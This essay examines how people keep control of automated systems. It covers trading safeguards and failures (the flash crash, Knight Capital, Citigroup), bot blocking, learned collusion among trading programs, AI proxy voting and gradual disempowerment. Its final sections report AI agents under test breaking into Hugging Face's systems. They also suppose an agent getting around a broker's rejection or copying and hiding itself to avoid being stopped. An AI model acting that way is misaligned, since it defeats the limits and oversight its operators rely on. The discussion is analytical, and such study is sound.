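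If software chooses what people see, anyone looking for control has to examine the programs that select content, and whoever sets their rules, rather than the programs that write it. One ranking system can affect what people read more than a million articles can, even though it adds almost nothing to a count of published text. Deezer's managers decided to exclude AI-generated tracks from recommendations, and its software carried out that decision. Listeners had no say, but Deezer plans to add a setting in December that lets them remove such tracks from their search results.

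## How people stop automated activity and undo its effects

Deezer can change its software's recommendations at any time, and a poor one does little harm in the meantime, but a faulty trading program can lose large sums before anyone notices. Brokers, exchanges and regulators have therefore set up several safeguards. Some block orders before they reach an exchange, some halt trading, and some cancel completed trades.

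### Limits before an order reaches the market

If the fund manager who wanted 600,000 shares at $50 types two extra zeros and asks for 60 million, worth $3 billion, her broker should catch the mistake. The US Market Access Rule, which the SEC adopted in 2010, requires brokers to have controls designed to stop erroneous or duplicate orders, and orders that would take a customer or the broker past a preset credit or capital limit. Each broker sets its own limits, but its chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

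The EU rules name five controls that a firm needs before its algorithms may trade:

- price collars, which reject orders priced too far from the market;
- a maximum value for an order;
- a maximum number of shares or contracts;
- a maximum number of messages to the exchange;
- a throttle that stops a strategy after it has run a set number of times.

In its 2026 briefing, ESMA distinguishes *hard blocks*, which a trader can't override, from *soft blocks*, which warn the trader but let her continue. With a soft block at $50 million and a hard block at $200 million, the $3 billion order would stop at the broker. A genuine order for $60 million would go through once she confirmed it. ESMA recommends having her confirm actively, such as by retyping the quantity. Traders mustn't get around a hard block by splitting the order, and any change to the limit should involve the firm's risk and compliance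 staff.

Splitting an order can get it past a limit even when nobody intends to evade the limit. An execution algorithm would turn 60 million shares into 300,000 child orders of 200 shares, each worth $10,000, and every one would pass a limit on order value. ESMA therefore expects firms to check the parent order as well, and to keep a running total of the child orders so that a program stuck in a loop can't buy more than the parent order specified.

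If these checks fail, the firm can use its *kill switch*, a control that cancels a system's waiting orders and stops it from sending more. EU rules require a kill switch. They also require the trader and an independent risk team to monitor the algorithm while it runs, so that someone knows when to use the switch. A kill switch can't return shares that the program has already bought.

US futures markets rely more on the exchanges' own judgement. In 2015, the CFTC proposed Regulation Automated Trading, which would have required specific controls at trading firms, brokers and exchanges. It would also have made some trading firms register and let the agency demand their source code without a subpoena. Most of the industry objected. The CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020) records a 3–2 vote to abandon the proposal. The chairman, Heath Tarbert, argued that it would have kept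 a 2015 list of controls in force while technology changed.

The CFTC adopted three broader principles that December. Exchanges must have rules to prevent, detect and reduce disruptions from electronic trading, must apply risk controls to all electronic orders, and must tell the CFTC about significant disruptions. The principles are easier to apply to new technology than a fixed list. But they leave more decisions to the exchanges, and the CFTC can object only if an exchange's choices are unreasonable.

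### Price bands, trading halts and cancelled trades

Exchanges have their own safeguards, because orders that are each acceptable can together produce an absurd price. US exchanges use *price bands* around each share's average price over the previous five minutes. For most of the day, the band for shares above $3 is 5% either way for large companies and 10% for most others. If the average is $50 and the band is 5%, nobody can trade the share below $47.50 or above $52.50. If the market stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

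A market-wide circuit breaker halts trading in all US shares when the S&P 500 falls far enough below its previous close:

| Fall in the S&P 500 | What happens |
|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute halt, if before 3:25 p.m. |
| 13% | 15-minute halt, if before 3:25 p.m. |
| 20% | Trading ends for the day |

These thresholds date from 2013, and the 7% halt took effect four times in March 2020. European exchanges must also be able to halt trading, but they set their own thresholds.

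As a last safeguard, an exchange can cancel a trade it declares clearly erroneous, returning the buyer's money and the seller's shares. This helps whoever made the mistake at the expense of whoever got a bargain, who may have already resold the shares. Exchanges therefore cancel only trades priced far from the market, and price bands now prevent most such trades during regular hours.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

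On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indices were already down more than 4% amid worries about Greece when they fell another 5% to 6% in minutes and then recovered. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (CFTC and SEC, 2010) traced the sudden fall partly to a fund manager's program that began selling 75,000 S&P 500 futures contracts at 2:32 p.m. *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010) valued the contracts at over $4 billion.

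The program was set to sell at a rate equal to 9% of recent trading volume, regardless of price or time, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, its target for the next would be about 900, and if panic raised the volume to 100,000, the target would rise to 9,000. Some of the volume came from fast traders passing contracts back and forth, so the program sold faster even though few buyers wanted to keep what it sold.

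By 2:45, the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. Traders who were building up or reducing lasting positions had sold a net total of about 80,000, while similar traders on the other side had bought only about 50,000. Other traders had to take on the remaining 30,000, far more than the high-frequency accounts ever held combined.

The exchange's software, CME's *stop logic*, stopped the fall by pausing trading in the contract for five seconds at 2:45:28. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but the exchange didn't match them (IFM, 2011). The pause was meant to interrupt a chain of stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell once the price has fallen to a certain level. Each one can push the price down far enough to set off the next.

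Prices stabilised when trading resumed at 2:45:33. The pause didn't stop the fund manager's program, which went on selling until 2:51 as prices rose. But it gave buyers time to come back, and the same selling then did much less harm. The recovery was incomplete. FIA, the futures industry's trade association, reported that the gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal but the number of waiting orders stayed much lower than before.

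CME Group (2010) rejected the emphasis on this sale, pointing out that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's volume and less than 9% of the volume while the program was selling, and that the fund was protecting a $75 billion portfolio against real economic risks. But both percentages count fast traders' back-and-forth trading in the total volume. The program's 35,000 contracts were more than two-fifths of the 80,000 that lasting sellers had sold by 2:45. The sale was far from the only cause, but the 1.3% figure greatly understates its importance.

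The pause also covered only futures. The New York Stock Exchange had slowed trading in some falling shares, but orders moved to venues that hadn't. Shares of the consulting firm Accenture traded for one cent at 2:47:54, more than two minutes after futures trading had resumed. Today's price bands apply on all US exchanges, so traders can't avoid them by sending orders elsewhere. The fall in the S&P 500 that day would set off today's 7% circuit breaker, whereas the threshold in 2010 was a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index.

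Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities. CME Group noted that Nasdaq had announced a cutoff of 60% from the market price. An investor who sold a $40 share for $15 therefore got it back, but one who sold it for $17 had to accept the loss, even if the price recovered ten minutes later.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about 10% of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012, one of its programs mistakenly made more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes while processing 212 small customer orders. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reconstructs how this happened.

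The program split parent orders into child orders. It still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, programmers moved the code that counted the shares Power Peg had bought or sold, and didn't test whether the function still worked. Without that count, Power Peg couldn't detect when an order was complete.

In late July 2012, Knight installed new software that was supposed to replace Power Peg and reused Power Peg's switch to turn it on. A technician copied the software to seven servers but missed the eighth, and Knight did not require a second person to check the work. When the market opened, the switch activated the new software on seven servers. On the eighth, it activated Power Peg, which kept sending child orders for parent orders that had already been filled.

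Knight had several chances to find the fault sooner. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned "Power Peg disabled", but Knight hadn't designed these as alerts and staff didn't generally read them. After the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit. The limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop orders. The monitoring tool didn't display it either, so staff had to remember it.

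Staff then tried to repair the program while it was still trading. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. The SEC faulted Knight for having no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. By the time Knight stopped the orders, it had bought about $3.5 billion more than it had sold in 80 stocks, and sold about $3.15 billion more than it had bought in 74 others.

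The program made about 1,500 trades per second on average, so nobody could have checked them individually. But a simple automatic comparison of the orders entering the program with those leaving it would have revealed the fault almost immediately. At the average pace, stopping after one minute would have limited the unwanted trading to about 9 million shares instead of 397 million. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for certain strategies in another part of the firm.

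The New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only the six stocks whose prices had moved by at least 30%. Knight had to keep or sell the rest and lost more than $460 million, about $10 million for each minute the program ran. The loss nearly bankrupted the firm, as the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reported. In 37 stocks, Knight made more than half of the trades while prices moved by over 10%, so some other traders paid too much and some got a bargain.

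Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), an essay by an engineer, warns against treating the SEC order as a full explanation of the accident. In the order, the SEC compares Knight's conduct with a rule, and almost any accident looks preventable once someone knows which check was missing. Still, Knight had a warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million after accidentally trading on test data. It fixed that fault without asking whether its other systems could also send orders by mistake.

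### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

Citigroup's error began with a person. On the morning of 2 May 2022, a trader in London wanted to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. He typed the value into the field for the number of units, which created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), from one of the two UK regulators that fined the bank, traces what happened to the order:

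| Stage | Value of orders |
|---|---|
| Trader's basket | $444 billion |
| Blocked before reaching the trading algorithm | $255 billion |
| Sent to the algorithm for sale over the day | $189 billion |
| Suspended while the algorithm was running | $163 billion |
| Sold on European exchanges | $1.4 billion |

At 8:56, the trader received 711 warnings in a single pop-up window, but he could see only the first 18 lines without scrolling. Most of the warnings were soft blocks, all of which he overrode without noticing the mistake. He could not override the 65 hard blocks, but these applied to individual stocks and did not limit the size of the whole basket. The bank's New York desk had limited basket size since 2013. The London desk had no such limit, and its limit of $2 billion per stock was much too high to make up for that.

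The algorithm was a VWAP program, so it sold the shares gradually, which gave the other controls time to work. They suspended 242 orders, but orders worth about $26 billion remained active until the trader discovered his mistake and cancelled everything at 9:10, after 14 minutes. By then he had sold about 24 times as much as he intended. An index of continental European shares had fallen by just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales.

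The staff who were supposed to monitor trading did not stop the order. One team had handed its duties to another desk at 8:48 because of planned leave, and that desk did not pass on any of the 284 alerts the order produced. A separate team's system filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024). That team emailed the covering desk at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order, and followed up four hours later.

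Cancelling the order prevented further sales but did not undo the $1.4 billion already sold, on which Citigroup lost $48 million. The two regulators later fined it a total of about £61.6 million. The hard blocks and suspensions stopped about 94% of the basket. Without them, the algorithm could have sold far more in the 14 minutes before the trader cancelled the order. The trader stopped most of the rest; otherwise the algorithm could have gone on selling the remaining $26 billion for the rest of the day.

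### Whether automatic limits count as human control

Programs trade too fast for people to approve each order. Drum (2010) described the flash crash as no longer happening at human speeds. People therefore set limits in advance, and machines enforce them. One could object that this only moves control from one program to another, since no person decides at the time whether to block an order or halt a market.

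But a limit can carry out a human decision, just as an execution algorithm does. An electrician who fits a 13-amp fuse decides in advance what should happen if the current gets too high. The fuse needs no discretion and works faster than she could. Similarly, an exchange that sets a price band at 5% has decided which trades it will refuse, and it can change the band if the results are bad.

A limit counts as human control only if somebody knows what it does and keeps it up to date. Citigroup raised the threshold of one important control at the start of the COVID pandemic, when markets were unusually volatile, and then failed to review whether it was still suitable. In May 2022, the control was still using a threshold set for the markets of 2020. Knight's $2 million limit, by contrast, reflected what the firm wanted but didn't stop any trades.

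ESMA expects firms to test their limits before use and after major changes, record how often they take effect, and revise them regularly. It also tells firms to consider the risks of trading signals from machine-learning systems. A maximum order value works whether a person, a simple formula or a neural network chose the order. It doesn't check whether a smaller order is sensible, so it limits the damage a learned strategy can do but gives people little control over what the strategy does within the limit.

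Automatic limits can also give people time to make decisions themselves. A five-second pause is long enough for programs to send new orders, but hardly long enough for a fund's managers to discuss whether to stop selling. An advisory committee that reviewed the flash crash thought CME's pause had worked well but might be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. The automatic 15-minute halts for US shares give people time to read the news, call a client or switch off a program before trading resumes.

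In Citigroup's case, the trader needed more restraint than the program did. The VWAP algorithm followed his instructions, and the bank's hard blocks prevented him from selling even more. The blocks reduced his control over the order but increased the bank's, since its managers certainly didn't want to sell $444 billion of shares.

### Asking bots to leave and making them leave

A website owner has less power over a bot than an exchange has over a trader. The owner can publish a file called *robots.txt* to ask particular bots not to visit certain parts of the site. A bot's operator decides whether the bot reads the file and whether it complies, and the technical standard for these files says that they don't control access.

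The available evidence suggests that bots comply inconsistently with robots.txt. In *Scrapers Selectively Respect robots.txt Directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) changed the instructions on their university's websites and tracked 130 self-identified bots for 40 days. The bots were less likely to comply with stricter instructions, and AI search crawlers rarely checked the file. The data come from one institution and are more than a year old, so they can't establish a compliance rate for the whole web. The findings also apply more to bots that identify themselves than to those that hide their identity, which probably comply less.

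Blocking a bot doesn't require its operator's cooperation. A server can refuse requests from a certain bot or network, or set a *rate limit*, the maximum number of requests one visitor may make in a given time. With a limit of 60 requests a minute, a bot would need almost three hours to make 10,000 requests. But if its operator spreads the work over 100 network addresses and the server counts each address as a separate visitor, the bot could finish in under two minutes. Exchanges rarely have this problem because every order comes through a member they can identify.

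Thales reports that rules set by website owners blocked about 12% of AI crawler traffic. The blocked crawlers hadn't necessarily ignored robots.txt, which only asks crawlers to stay away, because an owner can block a crawler without asking first. Owners also didn't necessarily welcome the other 88% of the traffic. Some may have wanted the visits, while others may not have known about them or how to stop them.

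Website owners have some power to stop bots, but they can do very little about what bots have already done. Even a perfect block only prevents future copying. If a crawler has already copied an article, the owner can't retrieve the copy and may not know who has it. The company that runs the crawler could delete the page from its collection, but removing the page's influence from a model already trained on it is much harder.

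### What made the trading failures stoppable

In all three trading failures, the exchanges and regulators knew or could find out which firm was responsible. The Market Access Rule and its EU counterpart make this easier by holding firms responsible for the systems they use, even if someone else built them, so there is always a firm with both the duty and the means to stop the program. ESMA says a firm that uses an outside supplier's algorithm must be able to suspend it without the supplier's consent. A broker that gives clients direct access to an exchange also needs its own controls on their orders, separate from any the clients have.

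Exchanges could cancel trades because they had records of every buyer, seller, price and time. In the United States, shares and money changed hands three business days after a trade in 2010 and 2012, and now do so after one, so an exchange can often cancel a trade before anyone has to send anything back. Nasdaq announced its cutoff on the day of the flash crash, but the CFTC and SEC needed almost five months to publish their full findings on what had happened.

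The damage was also mostly financial, and someone could absorb it. Knight lost enough to threaten its survival, but its customers kept their savings and the market opened the next day. Citigroup could easily afford to lose $48 million. People accept losses like these in exchange for fast markets partly because the losses end when the trading stops. If an error had released private medical records or damaged a power station, stopping the program after 45 minutes would have been much less successful.

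None of these programs did anything to avoid being stopped. Power Peg went on trading because Knight's staff couldn't find the fault, and Citigroup's algorithm stopped as soon as the trader cancelled the order. A kill switch for programs like these only needs to be fast and reliable, but a more capable system that could copy itself, hide its activity or persuade someone to leave it running would need much stronger safeguards.

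## When automation does reduce human control

People can lose control of machines that account for only a tiny share of an activity. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in an attack that lasted several days. If the agents had sent 10 million web requests, a hypothetical number, that would equal about an eighth of a second of traffic on Cloudflare's network, too little to change any published figure for bot traffic. Yet Hugging Face lost control over who used its systems, and OpenAI lost control over what its agents did.

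Control can also shift even when every program does what its owner set it up to do. This can happen if a few decisions settle many others, if programs with different owners behave alike, or if people depend on a system so heavily that switching it off would do too much harm.

### Decisions that settle many others

Whoever sets the rules of a ranking system, such as Google's, influences what many people see. Suppose a search service answers 100 million queries a day, and its engineers change a rule, moving one kind of article from third place to tenth in 1% of the results. That decision alters a million pages of results a day but adds nothing to a count of articles or visits. The engineers still have control, though they share it with very few people. They give some of it to the program if they set only a goal, such as keeping visitors on the site longer, and let it choose what to show.

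Shareholder votes can concentrate control in a similar way. An index fund holds the shares in a market index, such as the S&P 500, in roughly the same proportions as the index. It trades relatively little, but it can vote its shares every year. Suppose a fund owns 8% of a company, and the other shareholders who vote own 62%. If 52% of those other votes go against a merger, the merger loses without the fund's votes, by 32.2% of the company's shares to 29.8%. If the fund votes in favour, the merger wins by 37.8% to 32.2%, even if the fund traded none of the company's shares that year.

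Large investors vote on so many proposals that many pay firms called proxy advisers to research the proposals and recommend how to vote. In January 2026, JPMorgan's asset-management business announced that it would replace these advisers with Proxy IQ, its own AI platform (Fortune, 2026). The change covers votes at US companies, according to ESG Today's *JPMorgan Replaces Proxy Advisors with New Internal AI Platform*, which reports that the business manages over $4.5 trillion in assets. Private Banker International reports over $7 trillion.

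Proxy IQ may not decide those votes itself. According to an internal memo described by Private Banker International, it will analyse data from more than 3,000 annual meetings and produce recommendations for portfolio managers, so the managers keep formal authority. But if each meeting has ten proposals, they will receive more than 30,000 recommendations, too many to study closely. Their real authority depends on whether they notice the recommendations they would disagree with.

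Whoever sets the platform's voting policy may have more control than any portfolio manager. Suppose Proxy IQ recommends voting against executive pay above a certain multiple of the industry average. Lowering that multiple could change hundreds of recommendations at once. A manager who overrules five of them has much less effect.

Proxy advisers had this kind of influence over many investors at once. JPMorgan's move could therefore spread control more widely if other investors also build their own systems and give them different voting policies. But if they all buy the same model and use its default settings, their votes could become as similar as when they shared an adviser. None of this would change the algorithmic share of trading, which doesn't count votes.

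### Trading programs that learn to hold back

Programs owned by competing firms can together produce an outcome that none of the firms chose. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) used simulations to test whether trading programs could learn to collude, meaning that they compete less and all earn more as a result.

In each round of the baseline simulation, two traders know what an asset will be worth at the end of the round. *Noise traders* buy or sell for reasons unrelated to this value. A market maker sets the price after seeing the combined orders of both groups, but can't tell who sent which. The two informed traders profit from the gap between the price and the value, but the more they buy, the smaller the gap becomes.

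Suppose the asset costs $100 and is worth $112, each 1,000 shares bought raise the price by $1, and there are no noise traders for the moment. If there are *n* informed traders and each share raises the price by λ, the amounts each of them buys are:

when competing: (value − starting price) / ((*n* + 1) × λ)

in a perfect cartel: (value − starting price) / (2*n* × λ)

For two traders, this gives 4,000 shares each if they compete and 3,000 each if they act as a cartel:

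| Shares bought | Final price | Profits |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 each | $108.00 | $16,000 each |
| 3,000 each | $106.00 | $18,000 each |
| 3,000 and 4,500 | $107.50 | $13,500 and $20,250 |

Both traders do better if both hold back. But each does even better by buying 4,500 shares while the other holds back, so people who want to collude usually need a way to agree and to punish cheating.

Dou and colleagues replaced the two informed traders with programs that used *Q-learning*, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each program kept a table of estimates of how profitable each order size would be in each situation. The situation consisted of the last price, the last value and the current value. With 31 price levels, ten value levels and 15 order sizes, the table had 46,500 entries. After each round, the program updated the entry for the order it had just sent:

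new estimate = 0.99 × old estimate + 0.01 × (profit + 0.95 × best estimate for the next situation)

The programs began by choosing order sizes mostly at random, then gradually chose the size with the highest estimate more often. They couldn't communicate, had no instruction to cooperate and didn't know whom they were trading against.

The programs still learned to hold back. In a market with few noise traders and many investors who reacted to the price but not to news about the asset, they earned about 10% more than competing traders would. This extra profit was about three-quarters of what a perfect cartel could gain. In the example with the $112 asset, each trader would make about $17,500 instead of $16,000.

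In this market, the programs had learned to respond to large price moves in a way that worked like a punishment for cheating. Each program could compare the last price with the last value, so its table could contain different orders for rounds after moderate and large price moves. Dou and colleagues tested this by adding an unexpected order to the noise trading. The programs didn't react when the extra order was about 0.25% of a program's typical order. When it was 2.5%, 11.5% or 15%, both programs traded aggressively in the next round, by about the same amount in all three cases. The aggressive trading lasted about two rounds.

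In the example, two rounds of lower profit are enough to make cheating unprofitable. A trader who buys 4,500 shares gains an extra $2,250 at once, but then earns $2,000 less than the cartel profit in each of the next two rounds. The programs had only recorded which orders had paid off after which prices, and didn't do this calculation.

With a lot of noise trading, prices no longer revealed whether a rival had held back, and this kind of punishment disappeared. But the programs still earned more than competing traders would, because they learned badly. Suppose noise traders buy 10,000 shares. If the two programs buy 4,000 shares each, the price rises to $118 and each program loses $24,000. If they buy 3,000 each, the price rises to $116 and each loses $12,000. After a heavy loss, a program lowers its estimate for large orders and rarely tries them again, so it gets few new results to correct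 the estimate. A lucky profit distorts the estimates for less time, because the program keeps using the order that produced it and soon gets more typical results. The programs gradually stop placing large orders, and each earns more because the others trade less. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial stupidity".

Both kinds of collusion made prices less accurate and markets less liquid, meaning that orders moved the price more. Price bands and trading halts respond to prices that move too far, so they wouldn't help when the price moves too little, as when the asset worth $112 trades at $106 instead of $108. Each firm could still switch off its own program, but a firm that saw only healthy profits would have no reason to. The investors on the other side of the trades would lose money, and a regulator might not know about the collusion. Dou and colleagues add that competition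 law relies mainly on evidence of communication or shared intent, and these programs had neither.

In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, the columnist Aaron Brown (2025) objects to the word "collusion". He argues that to collude is to make a secret agreement, and by the study's own account there was none. This is a good reason not to accuse a firm of wrongdoing merely because its program has learned to trade cautiously. But the choice of word doesn't affect whether anyone has lost control. If the simulated result occurred in a real market, investors would get worse prices even though nobody had chosen that result.

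It is less clear that the result would occur in a real market. In a March 2025 version, Dou and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. All the programs used the same learning method with the same settings, which made collusion easier, though the researchers say collusion didn't strictly require this. Collusion also weakened as the number of informed traders grew. The programs needed between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle on a strategy, depending on the market. At one round per second, 20 million rounds would take more than three years of US trading hours and 50 billion would take more than 8,000 years, and real markets would change long before then. Firms can avoid the wait by training programs in simulated markets, as Dou and colleagues say hedge funds often do, but a program trained that way would still have to deal with rivals that weren't in the simulation.

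Other research suggests that the result doesn't depend on this model. HEC Paris' *AI Trading Algorithms Can Make Markets Less Competitive* describes a separate study in which AI market makers set prices well above competitive levels, even after long training. In that study, reducing the *tick size* (the smallest allowed price step), a standard way to encourage competition, could backfire. Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, warns that lessons from human traders may not apply to markets full of autonomous programs. He co-authored the simulations, so his warning isn't independent support for them.

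Regulators have taken the possibility seriously, but they cite less evidence from real markets than from simulations. According to Dou and colleagues, Gary Gensler said as chair of the SEC that machines in high-frequency trading were already cooperating without human input. His remark doesn't show how often this happens or what it costs investors. *AI and collusion* (2026), from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, cites a longer list of theoretical papers, experiments and simulations, but only "a few real-world, empirical studies", which concern the prices of products, not securities.

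The AFM found no reinforcement learning at the four trading firms it studied in 2022, but this may be changing. Dou and colleagues report that the SEC has approved a Nasdaq order type that uses reinforcement learning, and that some trading platforms have begun to offer bots that use it.

Firms may not be ready to notice if their programs learn to collude. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) reviewed the algorithmic trading controls of ten firms that trade with their own money and found weaknesses in how they tested algorithms and watched for market abuse, according to Linklaters' *FCA finds shortcomings in algorithmic trading controls*. The review wasn't about learned collusion, which would probably be harder to detect than ordinary market abuse because it leaves no messages between traders.

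### When switching off costs too much

The right to switch a system off gives people little control if they can't afford to use it. An owner has a reason to stop a system only if the expected harm from running it exceeds the cost of doing without it. The owner of a faulty program that loses $1 million a day will stop it if a replacement costs $100,000 a day, but may leave it running, even with a perfectly reliable kill switch, if doing without it costs $5 million a day.

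JPMorgan's reliance on proxy advisers is a mild example of such dependence, though on outside firms rather than a machine. The bank's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, had long criticised these advisers and called them "incompetent", according to Fortune. JPMorgan's asset managers could have stopped using them, but somebody had to handle the votes at thousands of meetings a year. They left the advisers when the bank had its own platform to do the work. The timing may also have been political, since President Trump had ordered an investigation of the advisers a few days earlier.

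The business now depends on Proxy IQ instead, but probably not heavily. If analysts needed two hours to prepare the votes for each of 3,000 meetings, the work would take 6,000 hours, or about 12 people working full time for three months. A company that manages trillions of dollars can afford this, so it could switch the platform off if the recommendations were poor. Replacing the platform would cost more if the people who knew how to analyse proposals left and nobody trained new ones. After ten years, the company might still have the right to switch off Proxy IQ but no staff able to do its work.

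A short stop can also be practical when a long one isn't. Market-wide trading halts last 15 minutes and apply to everyone at once, so no firm loses business to a rival that keeps trading. A firm that gave up its algorithms for a year would have to compete with firms that kept theirs. Anthropic, where Claude writes most of the merged code, might switch Claude off for a day to fix a serious fault, but doing so for a year would set the company back far more if its competitors kept using their own AI.

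### How replacing people could weaken their influence

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, cultures and governments serve human interests as well as they do in large part because they depend on people. People influence these systems deliberately, for example by voting or boycotting a company. They also have influence because the systems can't run without them. A company needs workers and customers, and a government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so neither can ignore them completely.

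If AI systems took over more paid work, people could lose influence without losing the vote or any other right. Suppose a government raises $80 billion of its $100 billion budget from taxes on wages. A strike that stops a tenth of paid work for a year would cost it $8 billion. If taxes on AI companies' profits later replace most of that revenue and wage taxes bring in only $10 billion, the same strike would cost the government $1 billion. Workers would still have the right to strike, but the government would have less reason to listen to them.

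Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states funded mainly by oil revenue, which depend less on taxing their citizens and can become less responsive to them. The comparison makes the mechanism plausible, but it can't show how strong the effect of AI would be, because oil states still need people as officials and soldiers, and some treat their citizens much better than others.

Competition would make the process hard to stop. A company that insists on human approval for every decision may lose customers to one that lets AI systems decide faster. Governments face similar pressure from rival states. Firms and individuals may also stop investing in skills that they expect AI to replace, which makes it harder to return to human decision-making. This could happen even if no AI system seeks power and each one does exactly what its owner asked.

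Kulveit and colleagues think that using one institution to correct another could merely move the problem. If AI replaces most paid work, for example, a government could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. People could then buy what they need, but they would depend on the government for money while it depended less on them for taxes.

The result may not look like a crisis at first. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative disempowerment*, in which people have a shrinking share of influence but may be richer than ever, from *absolute disempowerment*, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. They argue that absolute disempowerment could end in human extinction. That conclusion requires many more steps than the claim that a government listens less to people it doesn't need, and the evidence for those later steps is much weaker.

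On this argument, machines' share of an activity can cause people to lose control of it, even though the share is a poor measure of control. Similarly, smoking can cause lung disease years later, but the number of cigarettes a person smokes each day doesn't show whether they are ill now. People may therefore have plenty of influence when machines first take over an activity and lose it later, while the machine share stays the same.

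The type of activity matters too. Bot traffic can double without bots replacing a single worker or taxpayer. A market in which programs placed every order would still need human investors' money. Kulveit and colleagues describe trading as one of the few choices people have already delegated, and say that human decisions still guide most economic activity. A fall in workers' share of national income would matter more to their argument than a rise in the share of algorithmic trading from 70% to 90%. In the United States, workers' share has stayed close to 60% for over a century.

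To detect gradual disempowerment, Kulveit and colleagues propose measures for each of the three systems:

| System | How it has depended on people | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People work, earn wages and spend them | Workers' and AI's shares of national income; major company decisions made mainly by AI; AI spending without supervision |
| Culture | People create ideas and pass them on | Human and AI shares of widely consumed content; how common and how deep relationships with AI are |
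| States | People pay taxes, staff the government and comply with laws | Complexity of laws; AI's role in courts, policy and security; whether democratic processes still affect outcomes |

Some of these are activity shares, but they count activities that matter more to human influence. "Widely consumed content" leaves out the articles nobody reads, which Graphite's estimate includes. Other measures are harder to interpret. Laws can become more complex for reasons unrelated to AI, and a company can report that its board made a decision when the board only approved an AI system's recommendation. Kulveit and colleagues also list as an open research question how much influence people could lose before they could no longer recover it. Until that is known, it will be hard to tell how serious a change in one of these measures is.

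The philosopher Petr Jedlička doubts that people would let this process run its course. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. In his reading, they include only feedback that makes the problem worse and leave out feedback that could slow it, such as people seeing what is happening, organising and changing how their society uses AI. He cites the historian Alex Roland's comparison of technology to an open door, which people can choose not to walk through.

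Jedlička is right that a forecast of social change should include what people do when they dislike the change. Kulveit and colleagues do consider such resistance, including human oversight requirements, taxes on AI revenue and cultural norms against overly autonomous AI, but they argue that competition would weaken these measures. So the disagreement is mainly about timing. People could probably resist effectively while companies and governments still need their work and money. If they waited until those institutions needed neither, strikes and boycotts would achieve little. Neither paper estimates how long resistance would remain effective.

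Jedlička expects that fear of advanced AI could cause major social conflict before the technology does the damage others predict. He therefore objects to the smooth path described in *Gradual Disempowerment*, but this is not a claim that people will keep control.

Another possible objection is that people could keep their influence by owning the companies and machines that replace them. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the English landed aristocracy owned enormous wealth before the Industrial Revolution but still lost power to entrepreneurs. This shows that owning property doesn't guarantee influence later. But the entrepreneurs were people too, so the example doesn't show that power would pass to machines. It could just as well pass to a small group of people who own the most productive AI systems, and everyone else would lose control to those owners.

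### Whether the trading record applies to AI agents

The trading failures at Knight and Citigroup ended once people stopped the programs. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can control more capable AI with equally ordinary safeguards. They regard AI as a technology like electricity or the internet, which can transform society but remains a tool. A summary of the essay lists safeguards such as audits, circuit breakers and *least privilege*, which means giving a system only the permissions it needs for its task.

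Trading offers some support for this view. A broker could let a customer's AI agent buy up to $10,000 of listed shares a day but not withdraw money, and the broker's own system would enforce these limits whatever the agent tried to do. Narayanan also distinguishes between new AI methods, the products that use them, and the slower process by which people adopt and adapt to those products. If adoption is slow, people have time to find faults and improve the safeguards, as exchanges did after the flash crash.

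*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on Substack, rejects the claim that people can control AI without technical breakthroughs. It argues that Narayanan and Kapoor move too quickly from the idea that AI's effects will arrive gradually to the conclusion that AI resembles past technologies. A technology can spread slowly and still be unlike earlier ones.

The programs behind the famous trading failures did nothing to avoid being stopped, but they were also narrow and didn't plan. If a broker rejects such a program's order, the program may resend it or give up. An AI agent with a web browser, an email account and a budget has more options. If its only goal is to buy the shares, it might open an account with another broker. It could do this without wanting power or fearing being switched off, because getting around the rejection would be one way to finish the task.

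The Hugging Face attack is the strongest evidence from 2026 for this reply. OpenAI's agents worked together to cross a boundary that a trading program couldn't have looked for. One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called it "a major warning shot". Still, the agents were being tested, and outside investigators could examine afterwards what they had done. The attack shows that ordinary safeguards can fail against capable agents, but not that people were unable to regain control afterwards, which a stricter definition of loss of control would require.

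Some evidence from 2026 is more favourable to Narayanan and Kapoor. Anthropic's automated monitors show that a company can apply an ordinary safeguard to tens of thousands of general agents at once, although the monitors' low blocking rate is only weak evidence that the safeguard works.

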